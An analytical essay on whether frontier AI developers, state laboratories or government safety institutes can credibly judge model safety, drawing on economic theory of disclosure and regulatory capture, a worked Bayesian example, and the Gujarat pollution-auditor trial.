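# Can one institution credibly both build frontier AI and judge its safety?

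## The three arrangements and what makes a safety judgment credible

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that run on them. Before releasing a model, developers test whether it could help someone make a weapon or break into a power company's network, and whether it might do harm without being asked to. Most published safety verdicts come from this testing, so most come from the model's own developer.

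In November 2023, when Britain set up its own testing body, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) said that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the leading companies, and that nobody outside, including governments, could verify the results. Governments now test some models before release, but American policy still relies heavily on the developers. In September 2026 President Trump asked the leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) his administration has not explained how it will monitor them.

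Three kinds of institution judge the safety of frontier models. A state laboratory is a government-backed research body that trains its own AI models and also evaluates models for risk. An internal safety team is a group of company employees who test the company's models and advise on their release. A government safety institute is a public body that tests companies' models, usually by voluntary agreement, and builds no competing ones. Third-party auditors, which are private or non-profit bodies separate from both developer and government, also check some claims. State laboratories and companies judge models they built themselves. The question is whether outsiders have any reason to believe them, and whether government institutes, which build none, are more credible.

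### What a safety evaluation is

A safety evaluation is a test or review of whether a model could cause serious harm, through misuse or its own behaviour. A self-evaluation is one run by the institution that built the model.

In an invented example, a developer worries that its new model would help amateurs plan work with a dangerous virus. It recruits 200 people who know a little biology and gives half of them a search engine and the other half the same search engine plus the model. Experts then grade everyone's written plan. Ten plans pass from the search-engine group and thirty from the group with the model, so the model has tripled the success rate. Researchers call this kind of gain "uplift". The developer had earlier published a safety framework, its policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. In it, the developer promised to hold back any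 model that at least doubled the success rate until it had stronger safeguards, so it delays the release. When it does release the model, it describes the test and the new safeguards in a system card, the document that reports a model's capabilities, risks and tests.

Most of this depends on human judgment. People chose doubling as the threshold and decided how many hours the participants got, whether the model answered freely or with its usual refusals switched on, and whether the graders knew which plans came from which group. If nineteen plans had passed instead of thirty, the model would have been released on schedule. A twentieth pass would have reached the threshold, and that could have depended on one grader's opinion of one plan. The method is also still under discussion. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) says that CAISI, its AI testing centre, is accepting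 public comments on a draft guide to evaluating uplift until February 22, 2027.

Even with better design, it is much harder for a test to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability than to show that it has one, because a cleverer prompt or a longer attempt might have brought the ability out. When the UK government founded its institute, it acknowledged that evaluations might not reveal the full extent of a system's capabilities or prove that its safeguards work, and said the institute would not set out to designate any system "safe". A clean result means only that certain people looked for a danger, with certain tools and for a certain time, and did not find it, so its value depends on who looked and how.

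### Being right and being believable

A safety judgment can be correct without being credible, because credibility depends on what other people can check. Suppose a judge approves every model, and ninety models in a hundred are in fact harmless. The judge is right nine times in ten, but outsiders learn nothing from an approval because the other ten models get one too. The opposite case is probably more common. A company's testers know their model better than anyone else and report on it honestly, but readers who can't distinguish them from testers who shade their results have no reason to give them extra credit.

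A credible safety judgment depends on four conditions, and an outsider can at least partly check each one. The judge needs enough expertise to find faults, which an outsider can assess by looking at who does the testing and whether they have caught faults that others missed. The judge also needs enough access to the model to find those faults. Pre-deployment access, meaning permission to test a model before its release, is close to a minimum if the verdict is to affect the release, but the amount of access varies widely. A tester who gets three days with a nearly finished version learns less than one who gets a month and can switch the safeguards off.

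The judge also has to be willing to report what it finds, so it must have no stake in the verdict and be free from capture. Outsiders can't observe testers' motives, but they can check who pays the testers, who appoints their boss and who can block a report. Finally, the judge has to show enough of its work for others to tell whether it meets the other conditions, including its methods and numbers, the tests that failed for technical reasons and the dangers it did not test for. Strength on one condition does not make up for the absence of another, so even a disinterested expert can't credibly judge a model without access to it.

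When people ask whether a judge is free from a stake, they often treat conflict of interest, unconscious bias and capture as the same problem. A judge has a conflict of interest when she stands to gain or lose by the verdict, whether or not that distorts anything. A head of testing who owns shares in her company has one from her first day, even if every report she ever writes is accurate.

Unconscious bias can distort a tester's judgment even when he honestly reports what he believes. Suppose he gets two odd results on the same afternoon. One makes the model look dangerous, so he spends two days looking for a bug in the test. The other makes it look harmless, so he records it without looking for one.

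An institution is captured when it comes to serve an interest it ought to check, through money, careers, dependence or a shared outlook. If a public institute can test only the models that companies choose to lend it, and it gradually learns to write reports that keep companies willing to lend, it is captured even if none of its staff own shares in them.

Each problem needs a different remedy. If the head of testing sells her shares, her conflict of interest shrinks but remains, because the company still pays her salary. Selling shares would not help the tester with the two odd results, who needs a rule, fixed in advance, about which results get a second look. Neither step helps the institute, whose problem is dependence. Outsiders can also see a conflict of interest far more easily than bias or capture, because shareholdings and budgets leave records. They usually have to infer bias and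 capture from a pattern of verdicts over years.

### The state laboratory

The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which opened in 2020, is the clearest example of a state laboratory. The *Profile* by MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, counts it among the country's New R&D Institutes, which are state-backed bodies with good funding and facilities. MERICS argues that such laboratories are frontrunners in advanced AI in China, whereas big technology companies drive the work in the United States. Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director since July 2024, came from IBM and the online retailer JD.com. He supports building artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can do with their minds, and he also argues for strong guardrails on frontier models and for moving investment toward safety. His laboratory works on both, training and testing models,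 and it leads the drafting of Chinese standards that bear on large language models, so it also helps write the rules for measuring them.

The Shanghai laboratory has no evident power to stop another developer's release. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) explain in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* that China's 2023 regulation on generative AI requires providers to evaluate their own services, mainly to keep out politically sensitive content. The laboratory's research into whether a model could help with a chemical weapon falls outside that main purpose.

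The laboratory also belongs to the China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched in February 2025 on the margins of the AI summit in Paris. The association is a network of universities, state-backed research centres and research groups under the industry ministry. It only loosely resembles an AI safety institute, though its backers presented it abroad as China's version of one. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an AI Frontiers article that Singer and his co-authors drew from their longer paper, points out that the association's Chinese name literally means "network". Tsinghua University in Beijing provides its address and telephone number, and its website lists Zhou Bowen among its leaders. Its main job is to represent China in international talks on AI risk, and it also advises the government. In 2025 it had no staff or budget of its own and did not test models.

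Singer and colleagues think the design let Beijing avoid choosing among groups in several places that had been bidding to become the Chinese institute. They find the association's exact tie to the state unclear, although an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the powerful economic planning agency, has publicly confirmed that the government backs it. They also wonder whether one member, a centre for industrial development with little history in AI, is there to represent the "development" in the association's name and balance the members who care about safety.

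The association has no verdicts of its own, so outsiders who want to know how Chinese institutions judge a Chinese model's dangers have to look to the individual members that run tests. Singer and colleagues name three: the Shanghai laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and a research academy for information technology. They add that the quality of these members' evaluations is sometimes hard to judge.

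### The internal safety team

Companies organize this differently and reorganize often, but an internal safety team typically sits between the researchers who train the model and the company's leadership. The researchers hand over successive versions as training proceeds, and the safety team evaluates them, compares the results with the thresholds in the safety framework and writes a recommendation. This goes to an executive or a small committee, who must weigh it against the launch date, what a competitor has just announced and what a month's delay would cost. The chief executive usually has the last word. The board of directors may have the right to step in, but it knows the model largely through papers that management has prepared.

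The company founds the team, owns it and can dissolve it. The team's mandate is the safety framework, which the company writes and can change. The team has only the powers the company grants it, and normally it can only advise. A company could give its head of safety a veto over releases, which would be worth something, but the people who granted the veto could withdraw it whenever they wanted.

The team's findings may still be correct. Nobody else can match its expertise and access, because it sees the early versions, the failed experiments and the training data, and can talk directly to the person who wrote the code. But between the tester who notices something and the reader of the system card are several people who gain from a release, and each of them can soften a sentence without feeling that they are lying. The system card gives the reasons for a decision the company has already made,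 and it need not reveal whether the safety team had asked for a different one.

State laboratories share much of this structure, since their builders and testers also answer to one director. Their incentives differ, though, because a company has a product to sell, while a laboratory such as Shanghai's has to justify its state backing, which may depend on how its models compare with foreign ones.

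### The government institutes

Britain and the United States both announced their institutes at the AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The British one, UK AISI for short, grew out of a Frontier AI Taskforce from earlier that year, and its founding mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Its initial job was to test advanced systems, do safety research and pass information between companies, governments and the public. It is now called the AI Security Institute and remains a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests leading models before their release and supports companies in their safety decisions, but the companies make those decisions. According to its founding paper, the institute is not a regulator and holds no responsibility for any decision to release a model.

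Its American counterpart has been renamed twice. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, which belongs to the Department of Commerce. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer hold innovators back. After Trump officially renamed artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence", as TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reported, the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026.

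It is now somewhat unclear who is in charge of CAISSI. On paper it answers to NIST and the Commerce Department. But Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A few weeks later, two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. All of this rests on anonymous sources, though their accounts are consistent with each other. Critics in the AP story fear that political appointees could alter or mute findings in deference to the industry. Others see a benefit, because they think a small office close to the president gets more attention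 and perhaps more money.

Like UK AISI, CAISI cannot block a release. The governing text is Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which Trump signed on June 2, 2026. It provides for a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, receive them. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough at cyberattacks to be covered, and NIST's director has only a consulting role in designing the framework. A separate clause states that none of this authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that coverage has a gap if a major developer declines to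 take part. The administration finished the framework in August but had still not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

The US government can nevertheless get a model off the market, as it showed ten days after Trump signed the order. On June 12 the AI company Anthropic disabled two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after the government directed it to suspend access for everyone who was not a US national. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government did not disclose the directive. It came from the Commerce Department, CAISSI's parent, but it rested on export-control law, not on any power of CAISSI's. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use of the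 law unprecedented and reported doubts about whether it was legal. By July 1 the department had lifted the controls and the models were back. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reported that the department had never explained the controls. The government's judgment may have been right, but outsiders had no grounds for believing it.

An institute that builds no AI can still have a stake, and CAISSI's is written into its mandate. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists evaluating models for risks such as cyberattack and biological or chemical weapons among the institute's tasks. The tasks also include serving as "industry's primary point of contact" in the federal government, resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by other countries, and helping to secure "U.S. dominance"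 of international standards. The 2025 version already contained these phrases, so they are not a drafting error.

CAISSI's role gives it a conflict of interest. Finding a leading American model dangerous would embarrass the industry that CAISSI is there to assist and give an argument to the foreign regulators it is there to resist. Finding a Chinese model dangerous would do neither, and evaluating "adversary" systems is also among CAISSI's tasks. This does not show that the conflict has influenced any CAISSI report. But other things being equal, an outsider could reasonably give more weight to a harsh CAISSI verdict on an American model than to one on a Chinese model. UK AISI has a milder conflict of the same kind, since its founders expected it to help spread the use of AI in Britain.

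Judges with no stake at all are hard to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that Executive Order 14409 lets the NSA director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no competent outsider able to catch a mistake. It proposes using federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory as assessors, because their contracts restrict outside work and they do not rely on developers for money. This would remove the commercial stake, but the centres would still depend on the defence agencies that sponsor them, and the president has instructed those agencies to get the most advanced models to their own staff.

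## What theory predicts when the builder is also the judge

Judges with no stake in a frontier model are scarce, so it matters how a judge with a stake is likely to behave. Economists have studied this problem for decades, looking at salesmen, teachers, ministries and gas companies rather than AI developers. Four of their models are relevant, but each result depends on assumptions that fit some AI institutions better than others.

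### Silence as bad news

The most hopeful result for self-evaluation concerns a seller who knows more than the buyer. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) describes a salesman who has several pieces of data about his product and earns more commission the more he sells. He can report each piece, conceal it or describe it vaguely, but he can't lie, perhaps because the buyer can demand a demonstration or because the law punishes false advertising. The buyer knows what the salesman wants.

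Suppose each developer privately learns a safety grade for its model, from 1 (dangerous) to 5 (harmless), and all grades are equally common. If nobody published, customers would assume every model was a 3, the average. Developers with a 4 or 5 would be underrated, so they publish. Customers then know that a silent developer has a 1, 2 or 3 and assume a 2, so developers with a 3 publish as well. That leaves only 1s and 2s, so customers assume 1.5 and developers with a 2 publish too. Only developers with a 1 have nothing to gain from publishing, and customers can infer their grade even if they stay silent.

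Milgrom's own proof is shorter. The salesman can always disclose everything, so whatever he reports must leave the buyer at least as impressed as the full truth would. The buyer's estimates are therefore never too low. A rational buyer's estimates are also right on average, so they can never be too high either and must always match the truth. The buyer gets them right by assuming that anything the salesman withholds is very unfavourable, and the salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

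If this reasoning carried over to AI, self-evaluation would need little more than a law against lying. It fails when disclosure is costly, when readers are not suspicious enough, or when the buyer cannot detect withholding. Milgrom points out that ruling out the last case assumes a lot, in effect that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." A reader of a system card can't verify this, because the card may describe thirty tests without the reader knowing whether the developer ran thirty or fifty. Some developers may be silent about a test because they never ran it, and readers can't distinguish them from developers that ran it and got a bad result. An agreed list of tests would help, because readers would notice if one were missing. But Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find that the field lacks a stable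 scientific consensus, largely because the technology changes so fast.

Milgrom also analyzed a buyer who can take in only part of the data. If the salesman has twenty results and the buyer has room for five, the salesman shows the best five and the buyer assumes that the other fifteen are no better than the worst of those. The buyer isn't fooled, but he learns much less. Naive buyers do worse. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) describes later work by Milgrom and John Roberts on a decision maker who learns only what somebody tells him. Such a person gains from hearing several interested parties who want different things.

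### What an employer can measure

A developer can only disclose what its staff have found, and how hard they look depends on their own incentives. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies employees who have more than one task. One example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests do not measure. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, went further and gave her geography classes the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

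In the simplest version of the model, an employee divides her hours between two tasks and cares only about the total. Her employer has a rough measure of the first task and none of the second. He pays a fixed wage plus a rate, α, for each unit of measured performance. If α is above zero, only hours on the first task earn her extra pay, so she puts every hour into it. People will do some work without a bonus, so if α is zero she still works some hours. She doesn't mind how she splits them, so she divides them as her employer asks. When the second task is essential, the best contract is therefore a flat wage, even though the employer has a usable measure of the first task.

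When the tasks compete less completely for her attention, some bonus may be worthwhile. The best rate on the measured task then equals

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

divided by a term that grows with the noise in the measure and the employee's dislike of risk. B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C₁₂ is the extent to which more work on one task makes the other more burdensome, and C₂₂ is how fast the unmeasured task becomes burdensome by itself. If the tasks compete, a more valuable unmeasured task calls for a weaker bonus on the measured one.

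An AI company can easily measure launch dates, benchmark scores and revenue, but not how carefully someone looked for a danger, because careful and careless searches often both find nothing. If bonuses or shares reward launches, theory predicts that staff will put less effort into the search, even if nobody decides that they should. Paying testers for each fault they find would not fix this, because they would look for faults that are easy to find and count. Even within safety work, effort will shift toward dangers that have a standard test.

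Holmstrom and Milgrom show that an employer should put hard-to-measure tasks in one job and easy-to-measure tasks in another, even if the two workers are identical to begin with, and attach weaker bonuses to the hard-to-measure job. They also expect employers to restrict side activities most where performance is hard to measure, because bans can still direct effort when bonuses can't. For an AI developer, this supports using testers who do no product work, draw a fixed salary and hold no shares in the company. But they concede that an employer can't always separate quality from output. For example, a researcher who picks the training data affects how safe the model is, and the developer can't hand that part of her job to a separate tester.

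### Opposed advocates

A separate safety team still needs to know what to look for. The institution can ask the team to weigh the case for a release against the case for delay, or it can give each case its own advocate, as courts do. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why using separate advocates can work better.

In Beniers and colleagues' model, a decision maker can change course in either of two opposite directions or leave things alone. For an AI company, these options might be loosening a model's safeguards, tightening them or keeping them as they are. Evidence may exist for either change, and if both kinds turn up, they cancel out and nothing changes. The decision maker's contract with an investigator can tie the reward only to the final decision, not to the investigator's effort or evidence.

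A hypothetical example shows why it is hard to motivate a lone investigator to search for evidence on both sides. Each search costs him $10,000 of effort and has a 30% chance of finding evidence, and he earns a reward if the decision maker changes course. If he searches one side, his chance of the reward is 30%. If he searches both, opposing pieces of evidence cancel out, so he earns the reward only if he finds exactly one, which has a 42% chance (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). The second search therefore adds only 12 percentage points. To make it worth $10,000 to him, the reward must be about $83,000, and he then expects to collect $35,000 for $20,000 of effort. If each search had a 50% chance of success, the second would add nothing, and no reward of this kind could induce him to do it.

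Two advocates cost less. Each earns a reward only if her own side wins, which has a 21% chance (0.3 × 0.7) if she searches and no chance if she doesn't. A reward of about $48,000 is enough to make her search, because she then expects to collect $10,000, the cost of her effort. The chance that her evidence will ruin the other advocate's case doesn't weaken her incentive.

A company could apply this by telling one team to make the strongest case against a release. But the model assumes that agents cannot forge or conceal evidence, while a developer's staff largely control which results anyone else sees. It also assumes that the person who hears both sides wants the right answer. In most companies that person is the chief executive, who gains from the release, so no neutral judge hears the safety team's case.

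Beniers and colleagues add that if one advocate searches first, the decision maker can set the second advocate's reward according to what the first one found, so a full search costs less. But the decision takes longer or, when time is short, the search is less thorough. Safety testing often follows this order, with testers receiving a model after the builders have made their case for it. If the launch date is fixed, any delay in building leaves the testers less time.

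### Two regulators instead of one

Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, asked whether splitting an outside regulator in two makes capture harder. Laffont (2000), in *Multiregulation and Development*, explains the reasoning in words. A firm knows its own costs and the government doesn't, so the government may pay it more than it needs. A regulator sometimes obtains proof that the costs are low. If he reports it, the firm loses the extra payment, so the firm would rather share that money with a regulator who keeps quiet. To prevent this, the government has to pay him at least as much for reporting the proof as the firm would pay him to hide it.

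Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a firm will lose $10 million if a fault comes to light. A sole regulator who finds it could sell his silence for up to $10 million. If a second regulator has an even chance of exposing the same fault, the first one's silence saves the firm only $5 million on average, so he can't charge more than that. The government can then pay less to outbid the firm. Laffont and Martimort's result depends on their assumption that, in the secret bargaining, the regulators make offers the firm would accept whatever its private characteristics.

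Laffont himself says the main weakness is that the two regulators may collude. If they collude perfectly, the government might as well have one regulator. The government can make collusion harder by giving the regulators different information. Laffont also warns against reciprocal supervision, in which two parties check each other and can easily trade favours. Two AI developers that audited each other's models would be in that position.

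Splitting oversight between regulators has a drawback even when nobody colludes. *Coordination and the Provision of Incentives to a Common Regulated Firm* (Caro Burnett and Carrasco, 2011) models two regulators of one firm. When the regulators do not fully coordinate, they monitor the firm more than coordinated regulators would, but set it easier cost targets. The equivalent in AI would be a developer that answers more questionnaires but faces weaker safety thresholds.

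### The case for combining the roles

The builder's great advantage is knowledge. Laffont reviews work on central and local government, where the choice has the same structure. Local politicians have their own biases, but they know local conditions, so it may still be better to let them decide than to send a costly supervisor who starts out knowing nothing. Authority also gives people a reason to learn, since information is worth more to someone who can act on it. Park and Squintani (2024), in *The Choice of Political Advisors*, find a similar trade-off for a leader choosing between an adviser who shares her aims but has imprecise information and a more biased one who knows more.

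Much of what a developer's staff know about their model isn't written down, so the company couldn't give it all to an outside judge even if it wanted to. Separating the judge from the builder can also make staff less candid, because they may keep fewer notes if they expect those notes to be used against them.

Repairs also take longer when an outsider does the testing. A builder who finds that a model gives useful advice on growing a virus may be able to start changing the model the same afternoon. An outside tester has to reproduce the problem, write it up, persuade the company that it is real, and wait for a new version, and her access may run out before then.

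Laffont advises developing countries to start with fairly centralized regulation of technical industries and split it up later, because they have few trained regulators. Frontier AI has a similar shortage, since few people can design a sound test of whether a model helps with biological weapons. Every expert who leaves a company's safety team for an outside institute strengthens the outside check but weakens the company's own.

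### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. One model in five is unsafe, and safe models always pass. An insider finds the fault in 90% of unsafe models but reports only half of the faults it finds. An outsider finds the fault in 50% of them and reports 95% of what it finds. Any model with a reported fault fails.

Call the share of faults a judge finds *d* and the share of those it reports *r*. The judge catches and reports *d* × *r* of the unsafe models, so the remaining 1 − *d* × *r* pass. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a model is unsafe after it has passed is

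0.2 × (1 − *d* × *r*) / [0.2 × (1 − *d* × *r*) + 0.8]

In a batch of 1,000 models, 200 are unsafe. The insider finds 180 of these and reports 90, so 110 unsafe models pass along with the 800 safe ones, and 12.1% of the models that pass are unsafe. The outsider finds 100 and reports 95, so 105 unsafe models pass, which is 11.6% of the 905 that pass. If a model must pass both judges and they work independently, the outsider catches 47.5% of the 110 unsafe models that the insider let through.

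| Judge | Share of unsafe models that pass | Calculation | Chance that a passed model is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 | 0.110 / 0.910 | 12.1% |
| Outsider | 1 − 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.525 | 0.105 / 0.905 | 11.6% |
| Both, independently | 0.55 × 0.525 = 0.28875 | 0.05775 / 0.85775 | 6.7% |
| Insider, if an audit raises reporting to 90% | 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19 | 0.038 / 0.838 | 4.5% |

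The insider and the outsider are almost equally informative, for opposite reasons. The audit does better than adding the outsider because it uses the insider's knowledge. The auditor wouldn't need to test the model, only to compare what the company found with what it reported, but would need access to the company's internal records.

The 6.7% figure assumes independence, so that the outsider is just as likely to catch an unsafe model the insider has passed as any other unsafe model. This assumption fails if the outsider relies on the insider's data. Suppose the company chooses which version and which logs the outsider sees, so that the outsider finds the fault in only 20% of the unsafe models the insider passed. It then reports about 21 of the 110, and the chance that a passed model is unsafe is 10.0%. If it finds none of them, the chance stays at 12.1%, the same as after the insider's review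 alone.

Readers also don't know the reporting rate. If the insider reports everything it finds, a pass leaves a 2.4% chance that the model is unsafe. If it reports nothing, the chance is 20%, the same as before the test. A reader who expects a rate of one half on average should still put the chance at 12.1%, but that reader then trusts a pass from an honest company no more than one from a dishonest company. For the outsider, the range is only 11.1% to 20%, because it finds fewer faults and its honesty therefore matters less.

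In one respect the example flatters the second judge, because safe models always pass and an extra check therefore never blocks a good one. Laffont uses formulas by Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz that include such mistakes. If each of two reviewers wrongly rejects 10% of good projects and both must approve, together they reject 19%. The alternative is to let a project through if either reviewer approves it, which lets more bad ones through. When reviewers are as likely to approve a bad project as to reject a good one, requiring both approvals is better if

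(1 − ν) × V > ν × W

where ν is the share of good projects, V is the harm from accepting a bad one and W is the gain from accepting a good one. With four safe models in five, two approvals are better if an unsafe release does more than four times as much harm as a safe release does good. A model that might help someone start a pandemic would easily meet that condition, while a small update to a weak chatbot might not.

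A second judge can also change what the first one does. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, show that when disclosing verifiable information is costly, one party may reveal less because another reveals more, and an extra source can leave the audience worse off. If a company expected a government institute to publish test results, it might spend less on its own testing, and the insider's 90% would then fall.

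### Sales, prestige and access

A finding of danger delays a company's revenue and may lower its valuation. The company therefore resembles Milgrom's salesman, except that its readers can't check whether it has told them everything. It also has a reason to be honest, since a disaster traced to its model could cost far more than a delay. That reason is strongest for faults that would show up quickly and be traced to the company. It is weaker for harms that would build slowly, be impossible to trace, or fall mostly on people who aren't customers. The reporting rate should therefore differ from one danger to another, and a good record on software vulnerabilities would be weak evidence of how a company handles the rest.

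At a state laboratory, national prestige takes the place of sales. Rankings against foreign models are easy to measure, so Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning predicts that effort will go into them. A laboratory that tests both its own models and foreign ones also gains when the foreign ones look worse. But prestige can encourage candour if the government wants a reputation for serious safety research, because publishing a fault then earns credit. The direction of the bias depends on what the sponsors reward, which outsiders seldom see. A second state body would add little protection if the same superior could instruct both.

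Government institutes depend on companies to give them access voluntarily, so an institute may stay silent to get access to a company's next model, even if the company never proposes that exchange. *The Politics of Government Decision Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) considers a regulator who may come to identify with the industry, and a public hearing where watchdog groups can challenge the proposed rule. How well the hearing works depends on the watchdogs, who can do little about a report that the institute keeps private.

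When a British and an American institute both test models, neither can gain much by agreeing to stay silent, provided that each gets access regardless of what the other reports. But a company that is free to choose may give only the more lenient institute access, which is close to the rule under which either reviewer's approval is enough. Milgrom's sceptical buyer would treat a refusal to give access as bad news, and if the public did the same, it would matter less that access is voluntary. But the public may never learn that a company refused, and the company may have had an innocent reason, such as protecting a trade secret or meeting a tight schedule.

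None of these models gives the size of any effect. Laffont calls it an empirical question whether better incentives make up for the coordination lost through separation, and he quotes a warning by Pranab Bardhan and Dilip Mookherjee that generalizations about capture are "hazardous on the basis of theory alone". In the worked example, the insider is the better judge only if it reports more than about 53% of the faults it finds (the value of *r* at which 0.9 × *r* = 0.475). Experiments with paid auditors, and the history of agencies that had to promote an industry while policing it, give some idea of how far a stake lowers that rate. Theory also leaves open how many more faults outsiders would find with better access, and how often they miss the same ones as the insider.

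## Experiments and surveys on judges with a stake in the result

The best measurement of how much a stake in the result reduces honest reporting comes from factories in western India, where economists compared paid auditors' reports with surprise readings taken by other people.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit an annual environmental audit. Each factory chooses and pays its own audit firm. The firm visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the factory and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The system has safeguards that would look reasonable in a policy for AI auditors. The board recertifies audit teams every two years, no firm may audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor who files false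 reports can lose its certificate.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year trial that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the board. Before the trial began, plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit at a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

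The trial covered all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 plants for new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. Under the new rules, they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever the report said. Engineering colleges that never audited these plants then repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

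Near the end, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old rules. The legal limit for soot and dust in chimney gas was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the limit, and that 73% of the plants were at between 75% and 100% of it. The colleges found 59% over the limit. Auditors had reason to invent readings slightly below the limit, since these avoided a penalty without looking suspiciously good.

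Across all pollutants, the results were approximately these:

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the colleges | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

If the Gujarat auditors seldom invented violations, they reported about 35% of the real ones under the old rules and 86% under the new ones. The unreported violations include those they failed to measure as well as those they measured but left out. The hypothetical insider in the worked example, who found 90% of faults and reported half of those, reported 45% of all faults, a larger share than the Gujarat auditors reported under the old rules.

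Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest auditors.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less: six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants under the old rules. A few extreme readings at plants under the old rules enlarge this estimate, and capping them lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the board penalized plants. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases when a plant exceeded the limit tenfold,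 but in under 10% when a plant exceeded it by less than half, so honest reports gave mainly the dirtiest plants a reason to clean up.

The trial tested the new rules as a package, so it doesn't show whether random assignment would have worked without the surprise visits. The accuracy bonus probably helped, because reported pollution jumped when it began, although that comparison was not randomized. Tentative evidence suggests the surprise visits also had their own effect, since audit firms that had recently received one reported more accurately at plants under the old rules. The trial lasted only two years, and the colleges and auditors might have learned to collude in a longer one.

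The Gujarat trial applies most directly to third-party auditors of frontier AI. The auditors there were separate companies that could lose their certificates, yet under the old rules they missed or hid most violations because the plants chose and paid them. An AI company that hires its own outside auditor recreates that arrangement. The trial is less direct evidence about internal safety teams, which depend even more on the developer but usually have better reasons to want a safe product than a hired auditor has to want clean water.

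The remedy is harder to transfer to AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, enough to assign at random, and a regulator that could close a plant. Auditors and colleges also measured the same pollutants at the same places with the same technology, so a large and systematic gap meant that somebody had made up readings. AI evaluators do not agree on what to measure. If two competent teams test whether a model helps amateurs work with a virus, they may get different answers because one team wrote better prompts or gave the participants more time. An accuracy bonus would then reward the first team for guessing the second team's result. Surprise checks would suit the parts of AI testing that most resemble pollution measurement, such as a fixed set of questions with automatic scoring, provided the second team gets the same version of the model.

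### Bias that the judge does not notice

Many of Gujarat's auditors must have known that their numbers were false. Surprise checks and bonuses can deter deliberate misreporting, but they do less to prevent slanted results that a tester sincerely believes. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) looked for this sincere bias in three experiments, reported in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*.

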